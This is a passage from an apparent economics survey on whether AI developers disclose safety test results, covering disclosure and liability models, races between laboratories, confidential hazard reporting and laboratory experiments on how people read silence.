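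The audience also has to notice when a result is missing. *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies* (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2022) studies markets in which only some consumers know that a product may have deficiencies. In the example, suppose that half the buyers take silence at face value and pay 50, while the other half draw the right conclusion and pay t/2. A silent firm receives 25 + t/4 on average, and the process stops when this equals t, at a score of about 33, so a third of firms stay silent. Large companies and governments that buy AI systems can afford people who read system cards closely, but most individual users probably never open one. Laboratory experiments can measure how readily people read silence as bad news.

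### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that a cost of publishing stops unravelling partway. If publishing costs 10, a firm at the cut-off score t receives t − 10 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal at t = 20, so firms scoring below 20 stay silent and buyers pay them 10. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

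Buyers correctly estimate the silent firms' average score at 10, but they can't tell a firm with a score of 2 from one with a score of 18. That may not matter much for an ordinary product, but a regulator trying to find the few most dangerous AI systems needs to be able to tell them apart.

Verrecchia's assumption that publishing has a downside even when the result is good fits AI developers well, since a detailed account of a test can help competitors. It is less realistic to assume that this downside is the same for every result. A competitor can probably learn more from a test of whether a model can run an influence campaign than from a test of whether it admits its mistakes.

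### When outsiders don't know whether a firm has tested

Unravelling fails in another way if a silent firm might have nothing to publish. Ronald Dye analysed this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that publishing is free again, but each firm has only a 50% chance of having tested its system, and buyers can't see whether it has. The silent firms are then a mixture. Some haven't tested, and their average score is 50. Others have tested, found a score below t, and kept quiet. If q is the probability that a firm has tested, buyers pay a silent firm

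[50(1 − q) + qt²/200] / [(1 − q) + qt/100].

A tested firm is indifferent between publishing and silence when this equals its own score t, which gives

t = 100√(1 − q) / [1 + √(1 − q)].

With q = 0.5, the cut-off is about 41. Tested firms that score below it do not publish their results, so buyers cannot distinguish them from untested firms and pay both groups about 41. The tested firms in this group have an average score of only about 21. Untested firms lose because their systems have an average score of 50.

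The cut-off falls slowly as testing becomes more common. When 90% of firms have tested, those scoring below 24 hide their results, and when 99% have, those scoring below 9 still do. Even a little doubt about whether a firm has tested protects the firms with the worst results.

The same reasoning changes the result of the earlier example, where the prior risk was 30%. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a firm has run the test, and that any firm with a clean result would publish it. A silent firm has either not tested, in which case the risk is still 30%, or tested and found that its system is unsafe. Together, these possibilities give a risk of about 46%. If the outsider knew that the firm had run the test, silence would raise the estimate to 100%.

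So outsiders need to know that a test took place, as well as what it found. If buyers learned that a particular silent firm had tested, they would cut the price they offer it from 41 to about 21, and the known testers with the best results would start to publish. A public record of tests, made before the results come in, could therefore achieve much of what a duty to publish results would. Clinical trial registries apply this idea to medicine.

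The record should also show how many tests a firm ran. In the extreme case where each test gives a random score between 0 and 100, a firm that runs five tests and publishes only the best will report 83 on average, without lying about the test it reports.

Dye's assumption fits AI developers better for some kinds of test than for others. Outsiders can be almost certain that a large developer has tested a major new model on software tasks or for its willingness to answer dangerous questions. They are much less certain whether it has run an unusual test, such as one for a newly suspected form of sabotage. If a model is deployed only internally, outsiders may not even know it exists.

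Polinsky and Shavell doubt that a firm that has run no tests can prove that it isn't hiding results. A private auditor can confirm a test result but can't easily confirm that a firm doesn't know something. A government can do better because it can demand documents and compel people to testify under oath.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law that obliges firms to publish all their test results also changes their decision about whether to test, so it may not solve the problem of concealment.

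In the earlier case, where half the firms have tested, a firm that tests receives 58.6 on average, since it publishes a score above 41.4 and hides a lower one. A firm that doesn't test receives 41.4. Testing is therefore worth 17.2, and if half the firms can test for less than that, those firms will. If the law instead requires every firm to publish its results, a firm that tests receives its score, good or bad, which averages 50. A firm that doesn't test also receives 50, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding anything. Testing then earns a firm nothing extra, so no firm will pay for it.

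Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied free tests in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). If firms have no duty to disclose, buyers assume that every firm has tested, and unravelling leads firms to disclose their results. If they do have a duty, a firm can decline to test and credibly claim not to know the results. The duty can therefore leave buyers knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell credit Farrell (1986) and Shavell (1994) with the related observation that firms have more reason to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it.

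Polinsky and Shavell's own model is less extreme than the example with scores. Each firm sells a different product, knows what it would cost to learn the product's expected harm, and sets its own price. A test is still worth something to the firm under a duty to disclose, because knowing the harm lets the firm choose a better price. If demand is linear, this value is half of what the information is worth to society. Testing is always worth more to the firm when disclosure is voluntary, so more firms test.

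Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and say that they could not find a simple condition for when each one is. If firms must disclose, buyers see all the results, but firms run fewer tests. If disclosure is voluntary, firms run more tests and publish more good results, which encourages people to buy products they would otherwise have avoided, but firms keep the bad results hidden.

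The argument for voluntary disclosure looks weaker for AI because it relies on the benefits of publishing good news, while the main concern with AI is usually bad news. The harm from an undisclosed danger in one widely used system could easily outweigh the benefit of reassuring the customers of several safe ones.

The model also leaves out a major reason AI developers test, which is to find problems they can fix. Polinsky and Shavell's firms choose how much care to take before they learn how harmful the product is. An AI developer that finds a flaw before release can train the system further or add a filter, so testing is useful even if the firm must publish the results. Developers also must check whether a system works. A duty to disclose is therefore unlikely to stop them from testing for faults that would annoy customers. It is more likely to discourage tests for rare dangers to other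 people. Such tests bring the developer little revenue and may lead to alarming headlines.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that the conflict would disappear if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, because it could then require both testing and disclosure. Actual testing rules are limited. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and must test whether a mattress resists fire but not whether its smoke is toxic. AI regulators face a harder problem because they would have to write the tests while the systems and the dangers worth testing for are still changing.

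Publishing bad news could also reduce later learning, because early users who hear about a danger may avoid the product, leaving later users with fewer experiences to learn from. *Breaking Bad News* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board, 2026) finds that full transparency is still best for everyone when people learn only by seeing harm to those around them. AI users also learn from reviews, benchmarks and advertising, and it is less clear that the result holds with these additional, imperfect sources.

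### What liability changes

Disclosure matters less to buyers if somebody will compensate them for any harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare two legal rules, one of which is negligence, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In their model, firms always take the required care, so they never pay and buyers still bear the harm. The choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure is therefore the same as before.

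Real firms can't be so sure of meeting the standard, and a worrying test result may help a court decide that they didn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI systems, describes evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress the findings of investigations for fear that the findings could help get them held liable for negligence. A firm with the same fear might choose not to investigate at all.

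Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its liability costs to set the right price. If customers can prevent harm by using the product carefully, and lose their compensation if they don't, the firm also has a reason to publish bad results. For example, a developer liable for files its AI agent deletes would want customers to know they should keep backups.

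This works best for moderate harms to identifiable customers. No AI developer could compensate everyone affected by a large catastrophe. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study firms that can't pay for all the damage they might cause and that pay penalties only if damage occurs. Firms that think their product is riskier investigate it more, but still less than would be best for society. Poggi and Strulovici show that a legal system can do as well as possible with penalties that depend on what evidence the firm had gathered before the damage, without requiring the firm to report at the start how risky it thinks the product is. This seems practical for AI, since a court can look for test records after an accident if the firm has kept them.

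Strict liability can also lead sellers to test too much or too little. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, considers harms that nobody could discover until some consumers had suffered them. A seller may test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public finds out. It may also test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. This fear seems realistic for AI developers, whose employees often move between firms and sometimes speak publicly about safety.

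The problem continues after release. Ben-Shahar argues in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* that product liability law weakens manufacturers' incentives to learn about the risks of products already in use. He also finds that harsher liability after a recall makes manufacturers more likely to leave a product on the market for too long. AI developers hold most of the evidence about how people use their systems, so risks could go unnoticed if the law treats a thorough search of the logs mainly as a source of damaging evidence.

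Liability may also raise prices without improving safety. In one version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the company that provides an AI model must pay for accidents at the firms that build products with it. It passes the full cost on to them in its fees, and no one's investment in safety changes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) summarises a wider literature with mixed results. Firms tend to take too little care when consumers can't see how safe a product is, so liability could help, but empirical studies sometimes find that increasing it has little or no effect on safety.

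### When firms' risks are related

Polinsky and Shavell deliberately assume that each firm sells a different product, with a risk unrelated to any other firm's. They note that if all firms sold the same product, one firm's disclosure would affect the others. AI developers use similar methods and data, so the assumption of unrelated risks is one of the least suitable for them.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites a 2026 paper by Friehe and Schulte on how mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks affect firms' decisions to test. In June 2026 Schulte gave a talk in Bonn, *Product Liability, Harm Level Correlation, and Incentives to Acquire and Disclose Product Risk Information*, on how liability and correlated harm affect firms' incentives to test and to disclose. Friehe and Schulte's earlier paper, *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product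 liability*, finds that a firm may test too little when it isn't liable for all the harm, but that it may also test too much, even under full liability.

The example with scores illustrates how correlation can affect disclosure. Suppose that two firms' systems always have the same score, that each firm has an even chance of having tested, and that disclosure is voluntary. Before either firm has had a chance to publish, the probability that neither has tested is one in four, compared with one in two for a single firm. Silence from both therefore looks more suspicious, and the cut-off below which a tested firm hides its result falls from 41 to 33.

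But each firm also has less reason to test, because a good score published by its rival raises what buyers will pay for its own system too. The value of testing falls from 17.2 to 11.1, so a firm for which a test costs 15 would now wait for its rival to test instead. Correlation therefore makes tested firms more willing to publish but makes firms less willing to test. This is free-riding again, but on a rival's published test instead of its release.

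The example assumes that the two firms don't compete for customers. AI developers do, so a developer gains even less from publishing results that also reassure its rival's customers. But no two developers' systems are equally safe, and differences in training and safeguards give each developer some reason to test its own system.

### Firms or regulators as investigators

If firms have too little reason to investigate, a regulator could do it for them. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. The more the firm investigates, the more likely it is to discover any harm, but the less likely it is to finish the product. The regulator can act only after the product is on the market. If the regulator knows how harmful the product is, it can ban the product,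 or allow it and fine the firm up to its whole profit. If it doesn't know, it can investigate, and it may be able to ban the product as a precaution.

Figueroa and colleagues find that most of the responsibility should go to whoever can investigate more cheaply. But a regulator that behaves efficiently leaves the firm with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that uncovers harm only exposes itself to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, and a firm could avoid the ban by showing that the harm is tolerable. However, the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly take all the firm's profit, so the firm gains nothing by avoiding the ban.

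To get firms to investigate, the rules have to allow bans without proof of harm and leave some profit to firms that reveal what they found. Even then, inducing investigation isn't always worthwhile. In one set of examples, the product is worth 2 to society before subtracting the harm. When the expected harm is 1.35, the firm should ideally spend 37% of its resources on investigation, but getting it to do so would distort the regulator's decisions too much, so the best available rules induce none. When the expected harm is 1.82, the best rules induce the firm to spend 40%, close to the ideal of 45%.

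Competition makes each firm investigate less, because it could use the same resources to help win the market. In another example, a firm without competitors spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. With two firms, neither investigates if product development largely determines who wins. If luck matters much more, each spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 52%, which is higher than with a single firm.

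The conflict over resources fits AI developers well. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, never delivered it, and later disbanded the team. The assumption that regulators get involved only after launch is partly out of date, since British and American government testers examine some models beforehand. Figueroa and colleagues also have in mind products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos. A developer can change the filters on an AI system it hosts, but can do little about a model that people have downloaded.

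The least suitable assumption is that a firm's findings become public immediately. Figueroa and colleagues say that if firms could hide their findings, regulators would become more cautious, and that this could make firms either more or less willing to investigate. A firm that can hide bad results risks less by investigating, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, and it might also need good results to escape a precautionary ban.

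They suggest that regulators do most of the investigation in aerospace, where methods are well established, and that firms do most of it for digital platforms, which regulators find hard to assess. They suggest sharing the work for gene editing, where both sides find investigation expensive. Advanced AI seems closer to gene editing, since developers are short of computing power and governments are short of specialists.

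### Testing first, release second

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles treat testing and release as separate stages. They consider AI systems whose effects on third parties are very uncertain, and find that neither requiring official approval nor requiring tests is enough to produce the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, however, compulsory testing combined with liability for harm comes close to that outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

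It makes sense that the two rules would work better together. A firm that must test can't protect itself by staying ignorant or by pretending it hasn't tested. Liability gives it a reason to act on what it learns and to avoid building an unnecessarily risky system.

The focus on harm to third parties suits AI better than Polinsky and Shavell's assumption that the victims are customers. How hard it is to test a system depends on the danger. A developer can measure common faults with a few thousand queries, but for rare and severe harms, a first stage large enough to be informative may already expose many people to the system.

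## Models in which a rival reads the disclosure

A rival can also learn from a safety report how advanced a system is, as the influence-campaign test of Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrated. The rival may then decide to hurry, a response Ding calls pursuit. A developer that expects pursuit has a reason to keep quiet about a danger even if it would lose no customers by disclosing it.

### Why advanced laboratories keep quiet

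In Ding's model, laboratory A has just finished a safety evaluation. Only A knows whether the evaluation found a dangerous capability and whether its research has reached an advanced stage. If A has found a hazard, it can publish evidence that others can check. The evidence proves that the hazard is real but doesn't measure A's progress. The rival, laboratory B, can still infer something about that progress, because advanced projects find hazards more often. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a hazard, and 70% of the laboratories that find one are advanced, compared with 10% of those that find nothing.

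B then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if A isn't, because B has more to gain by catching up with an advanced rival. Once B knows about the hazard, it also loses 6 by speeding up, half of which is the extra risk of rushing into a danger that A has just confirmed. So B gains by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above 60%. Without a warning, B keeps to its schedule.

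A receives a return for each warning, partly because defenders respond by patching software or tightening filters, which reduces the chance of an accident that would also hurt A. The return may also include a subsidy. A has to pay to validate and redact the evidence, and this cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. If B pursues, an advanced A loses 3 and a less advanced A loses 1, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead. If two laboratories have the same evidence and the same validation and redaction costs, it is therefore possible that only the less advanced one will publish.

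Every warning proves the same thing, but B pursues after only some of them because neither always pursuing nor never pursuing would be stable. Suppose that A's return is 4. If B never pursued, both kinds of laboratory would report whenever their costs were below 4, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would do better to pursue. If B always pursued, advanced laboratories would report only when their costs were below 1, and others only when their costs were below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and pursuit would lose money. In equilibrium, B pursues after 61% of warnings, and 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard report it, compared with 28% of the others. Advanced laboratories then issue 60% of warnings, which leaves B indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing.

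A real laboratory presumably wouldn't decide at random, but Ding shows that the results are similar if rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up. Those with spare computing power might pursue after a warning that others ignore.

A return of 7 is high enough that a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others report even though B pursues every time. At a return of 1 or less, there can also be an outcome in which no laboratory reports. B would take any report as a sign of an advanced laboratory and always pursue, so no laboratory reports and B never learns that it was wrong. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile because a less advanced laboratory loses less from pursuit and has more to gain by reporting, so B should realise that the first laboratory to report is probably not advanced.

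### When a warning makes an accident less likely

In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on balance if fewer than 75% of them trigger pursuit. The table gives the results for different returns. The reporting rates in the first two rows follow from Ding's formulas.

| | Advanced laboratories reporting | Others reporting | Pursuit per public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
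|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 0.75 (no subsidy) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| Return of 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| Return of 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| Return of 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| Return of 4, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

The changes are small because most projects have no hazard to report, and laboratories do not disclose most of the hazards they find. Without any warnings, the average chance of an accident is 3.6%.

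In this model, unsubsidised warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if a lower risk is all that A gains by publishing. A would suffer in the accident too, and it knows that a warning might provoke B. It must also pay to prepare the report and accept some damage to its lead. A will therefore publish only when the protection defenders provide outweighs the danger from B's pursuit.

If a laboratory is subsidized to publish a warning, its willingness to publish doesn't necessarily show that the warning reduces risk, since it may publish for the money even when the warning does more harm than good. Ding points out that publicity or legal protection could have the same effect. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic's willingness to publish is weaker evidence that the warning reduced the risk. Willingness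 to publish also doesn't show that a warning reduces overall risk if the warning protects A's own users while pursuit endangers other people.

Some subsidy can still be worthwhile. In the example, A loses 25 in an accident and B loses 100, but A ignores B's loss and so warns too rarely. A subsidy of about 1.7, which brings the return to 2.475, nearly doubles the reduction in risk. Larger subsidies reduce the risk by less, and above a return of 4.95, warnings make an accident more likely. If A lost 140 or more in an accident, with Ding's other numbers unchanged, any subsidy would increase the risk.

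Between returns of 0.75 and 6.6, the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60%. A bigger subsidy tempts more advanced laboratories to report, but B then pursues more often, which deters enough of them to keep the share constant. A regulator who checked only that the warnings were accurate and came from the usual mix of laboratories would miss that each warning had become more likely to set off a race.

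### Telling defenders without telling the rival

Ding then gives A a second option, a confidential report that goes to defenders but not to B. It reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and A's return is 3.75 instead of 4.

Adding this confidential channel cuts the share of public warnings after which B pursues from 61% to about 8%. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, and loses 3 if it warns publicly and B pursues, so it prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance of pursuit exceeds 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If B pursued more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, all the public warnings would come from less advanced laboratories, and B would have no reason to pursue. Only about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the channel, but B rarely pursues because the rest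 would switch to it if B pursued more often.

Both kinds of laboratory report more hazards as a result, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. Replacing public warnings with confidential ones would reduce the risk less than using both, because confidential reports reach fewer defenders. Ding's formulas imply that the confidential channel alone would lower the risk by 0.125 points, compared with 0.159 for both.

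Ding doesn't calculate the effects of compulsory reporting, but they can be worked out from the formulas. If every laboratory that found a hazard had to publish it, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, B would pursue every time, and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 points. If they all had to report confidentially, it would fall by 0.4 points, which is better than any voluntary arrangement in the table. Both figures assume that laboratories run the same tests as before, but a duty to report can discourage testing.

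The confidential channel also has to stay secret, and if software companies suddenly rush out patches for dozens of products, a competent rival may guess why. And a report that only defenders see doesn't help users choose between products or voters decide how strictly to regulate them.

Whether disclosure leads B to pursue depends on how strongly the hazard suggests that A is advanced. If only half of the laboratories that found a given hazard were advanced, B would never pursue in the example, because the confirmed danger would outweigh the news of progress. Evidence that a model can break into computer networks suggests an advanced developer, but evidence that a chatbot encourages users' delusions probably doesn't, so fear of pursuit is a poor excuse for hiding the latter. Pursuit also depends on whether B can catch up. If A's lead were too large, news of it would discourage B, and advanced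 laboratories would have a reason to publish.

Finally, B must not already know how advanced A is. Rivals can test a publicly sold system themselves, so they learn little from a warning about it. The model fits systems in private testing or internal deployment much better. Even there, a developer may reveal its progress directly, as Anthropic did by publishing benchmark results alongside its warning about Mythos Preview. Ding gives one example of a rival reacting quickly to news of progress, though it involved no safety warning. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

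### When publishing failures makes no difference

A disclosure can also make a rival give up. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms considering the same project, which is either good for all or bad for all. Each firm runs its own free tests, which can reveal that the project is bad but never prove that it is good. The first firm to invest takes the whole market. A firm whose test shows that the project is bad drops it, and its rivals may or may not learn of the result.

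If firms can keep failures secret, a firm that is ahead must consider that its rivals may not have invested because they found a flaw and quietly gave up. Economists call this problem the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The risk makes firms wait longer before investing so that they can run more tests of their own.

Suppose that the project costs 60, pays 100 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and is equally likely to be either. A firm breaks even if it invests when it is 60% sure that the project is good. It would like to wait until it is surer, but a rival could then invest first, so competition pushes both firms to invest at 60%. If they publish their failures, they reach 60% sooner and therefore invest sooner. With two firms, publishing every failure rather than none halves the time to the earliest possible launch.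 Either way, their expected profits are zero and they launch two thirds of the bad projects.

Publishing test results would help if the firms cooperated, because they would use the information to make better decisions. In a winner-take-all race between identical firms, they use it only to move faster. This is a strong reason to doubt that publishing test results would by itself make AI releases safer.

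Bobtcheff and colleagues measure welfare by the firms' profits, which leaves out the harm a bad project might do to others. They also consider a planner who dislikes failure more than the firms do. In the example, a planner who thinks a failure is more than 1.5 times as bad as a success is good would prefer firms to keep their results private, because secrecy makes them launch later. This is a weak argument for secrecy, since the firms still eventually launch two thirds of the bad projects. The delay is most valuable if somebody uses it to develop safeguards, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

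### Why unequal disclosure can be better

The result changes when one firm publishes more than the other. Suppose an open firm publishes all its failures and a secretive firm publishes none. The secretive firm learns from both sets of tests, while the open firm learns only from its own. The secretive firm can safely wait until the open firm is 60% sure of the project, because the open firm has no reason to invest earlier. By then, the secretive firm is 69% sure. It makes an expected profit of 6.7 and the open firm breaks even. Together they do better than two equally open or equally secretive firms, which make nothing.

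This is why a rule that applies to everyone can backfire. If the secretive firm publishes none of its failures and its rival publishes half, their joint profit is 3.3. If a new rule raises both rates by 50 percentage points, so that the secretive firm publishes half and its rival publishes all, joint profit falls to about 2.7 because the secretive firm loses some of the advantage that allowed it to wait. If the rule requires both to publish everything, joint profit falls to zero.

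Less severe competition reverses the first of these results. If the firm that comes second still earns 25 when the project is good, the same increase in publication raises joint profit from 27.8 to 28.5. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend making the race less winner-take-all before promoting transparency. If firms can choose how much to disclose, they recommend a moderate subsidy, at which each firm is equally likely to publish everything or nothing. A smaller or larger subsidy makes the firms more likely to choose the same policy.

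A regulator is unlikely to tell one AI developer to publish its failures while encouraging its competitor to hide them. The gain is also entirely profit that the secretive firm makes by free-riding on the open firm's tests. A more useful lesson is that the race between firms can make a disclosure rule fail even if every firm obeys it.

### Learning how close the race is

Developers may also learn how capable their competitors are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous technology, and *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applies the same analysis to AI. Each contestant starts with some level of research capability and decides how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, and if it chose 80% of full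 safety, the chance of a disaster is 20%.

Revealing the contestants' capabilities has two opposing effects. If they discover that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader can afford to be careful and the laggard has little hope of winning. If they discover that they are close, both cut corners. Which effect is stronger depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, written m, which determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. That chance is

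1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where a lead of 1 is as large as the amount of performance that full safety costs. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

The danger of a close race is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its initial lead in capability divided by its enmity, a number up to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that starts 0.45 ahead chooses half of full safety. One that starts only 0.09 ahead chooses a tenth, which makes the chance of a disaster 90% if it wins. If capabilities are private, contestants can't respond to the size of the gap. Capable ones are fairly careful because they expect to win, and weak ones take more risks.

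In the simulations, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public information could also be more dangerous, but that model assumed that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race gets riskier if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each contestant then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The loser's safety does seem to matter in AI, where a developer can cause an accident without winning the race.

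Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik instead spurred the United States on, by showing that it was in a close race it had not treated as urgent. These cases show that both reactions happen, but they don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

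They advise revealing capabilities early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and being more careful near the end, when a little more effort could decide the outcome. In 2023 they described AI as a technology surrounded by hype and cited experts who thought transformative systems were still decades away. That picture looks dated after September 2026, when the heads of several leading developers called for slowing frontier development. If developers now think the race is close to being decided, the case for revealing capabilities under this model is weaker than it was.

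### Capabilities that rivals see late

Information about a competitor's progress could also help firms slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change how fast they develop technology at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

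Whether the firms race or pace depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once technology has got ahead of safety. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when the hazard is below 0.5, and only pacing is stable when it is above 1. In between, either can happen. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing merely gives up its lead.

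Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag between developing a system internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly breaks a mutual slowdown can build up a lead throughout the lag. Its rival will start racing when it finds out, but too late to close the gap. With a hazard between the two limits, pacing can therefore survive only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and the example's other numbers are unchanged, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum falls to 0.09. A firm that cheats has less to fear from a race when the technology is less dangerous, so its rival has to find out sooner. These units don't correspond to months or years, so we can't use the model to judge whether the lags at real AI firms are too long.

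Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by having an independent AI evaluator such as METR work inside the firm. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it. Racing remains a stable outcome however short the lag is, because no firm wants to be the only one to slow down.

This version of the model assumes that a system creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. This simplifies the mathematics but is unrealistic for AI. A developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which would make cheating more tempting. The system might also cause harm during that work, which would make cheating less tempting.

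Faster detection doesn't always help either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop development permanently but suspect that their rival might be the kind that never stops. Each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When detection is slow, waiting for confirmation is dangerous, and moderately trusting firms may both stop at once. Somewhat faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, so each may wait for the other instead. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. This waiting resembles the free-riding on a rival's release described earlier, except that each firm waits for the other to stop.

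### Why the advice differs

The models give conflicting advice largely because they are about different kinds of news and allow different responses to it.

| Model | What the rival learns | How it can respond | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | A hazard exists, and the firm that found it may be advanced | Speed up its research | Add a confidential channel and limit rewards for public warnings |
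| Bobtcheff and colleagues | A project that both firms are considering is bad | Drop the project | Make the race less winner-take-all before promoting transparency |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How capable its competitor is | Put more or less effort into safety | Reveal capabilities early in the race, with more caution near the end |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | How far its competitor has got internally | Keep pacing or start racing | Reveal internal progress quickly |

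The models conflict most sharply on whether a rival should know about a developer's unreleased systems. In Ding's model, the rival makes a single decision, and learning that the developer is ahead can only encourage it to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep responding to each other, so a firm that learns its competitor has not pulled ahead can go on holding back. Revealing progress is valuable in that model because it protects a mutual slowdown. If the firms are already racing, they have no slowdown to protect, and Ding's warning about pursuit seems more relevant.

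A single evaluator could in principle give defenders details of hazards in confidence and tell rivals only whether each firm was keeping to an agreed pace. While everyone complied, rivals would learn nothing that made them want to speed up. But if the evaluator reported that a firm had broken the agreement, the others would learn that that firm might be ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy depends on the others then starting to race, because the threat of a race deters firms from cheating.

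## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and racing

The models assume that people correctly interpret a firm's silence, and that firms watch their rivals and respond in their own interest. Economists have tested parts of these assumptions by paying people to play games based on simplified versions of the models. No laboratory experiment has yet tested the whole problem of AI release, but the existing ones show where people depart from the theory.

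### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether audiences treat silence as bad news, as the unravelling argument assumes. In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then decided how to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete.

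Jin and colleagues asked both senders and receivers what they expected. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would act, and their expectations were right on average. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Even a modest error by buyers can let many firms hide low scores. In the earlier example, safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publication is free. Suppose buyers overrate silent firms by 10 points. If firms scoring below t stay silent, each receives t/2 + 10, which equals t when t is 20. The lowest-scoring fifth of firms can therefore hide their scores, the same share as if buyers judged perfectly but publishing cost 10. If buyers overrate silent firms by 20 points, two fifths can hide their scores.

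The exception for repeated feedback may not apply to people who buy AI systems. A player in a laboratory can find out within minutes what a silent sender was hiding, but someone who buys a system from a developer that published no sabotage tests may never find out, or may learn only years later from a lawsuit. A regulator with access to private results could supply some of the missing feedback by later announcing what silent developers had known, though nobody has tested whether buyers would learn from that.

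### Waiting for somebody else's trial

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested whether people free-ride on others' experiments, using the model that Keller, Rady and Cripps illustrated with oil exploration. They split 100 people in Sydney into 40 groups of two or three. Each person could switch at any time between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one, which had an even chance of being good. A good risky option paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds, and a bad one paid nothing. Games lasted two minutes on average, and people could see what the others in their group chose and won.

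In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so each person could learn from the others' trials. In the other half, the computer decided this separately for each person, so the others' trials were no guide. Any difference in behaviour between the two kinds of group should come from the chance to learn from others.

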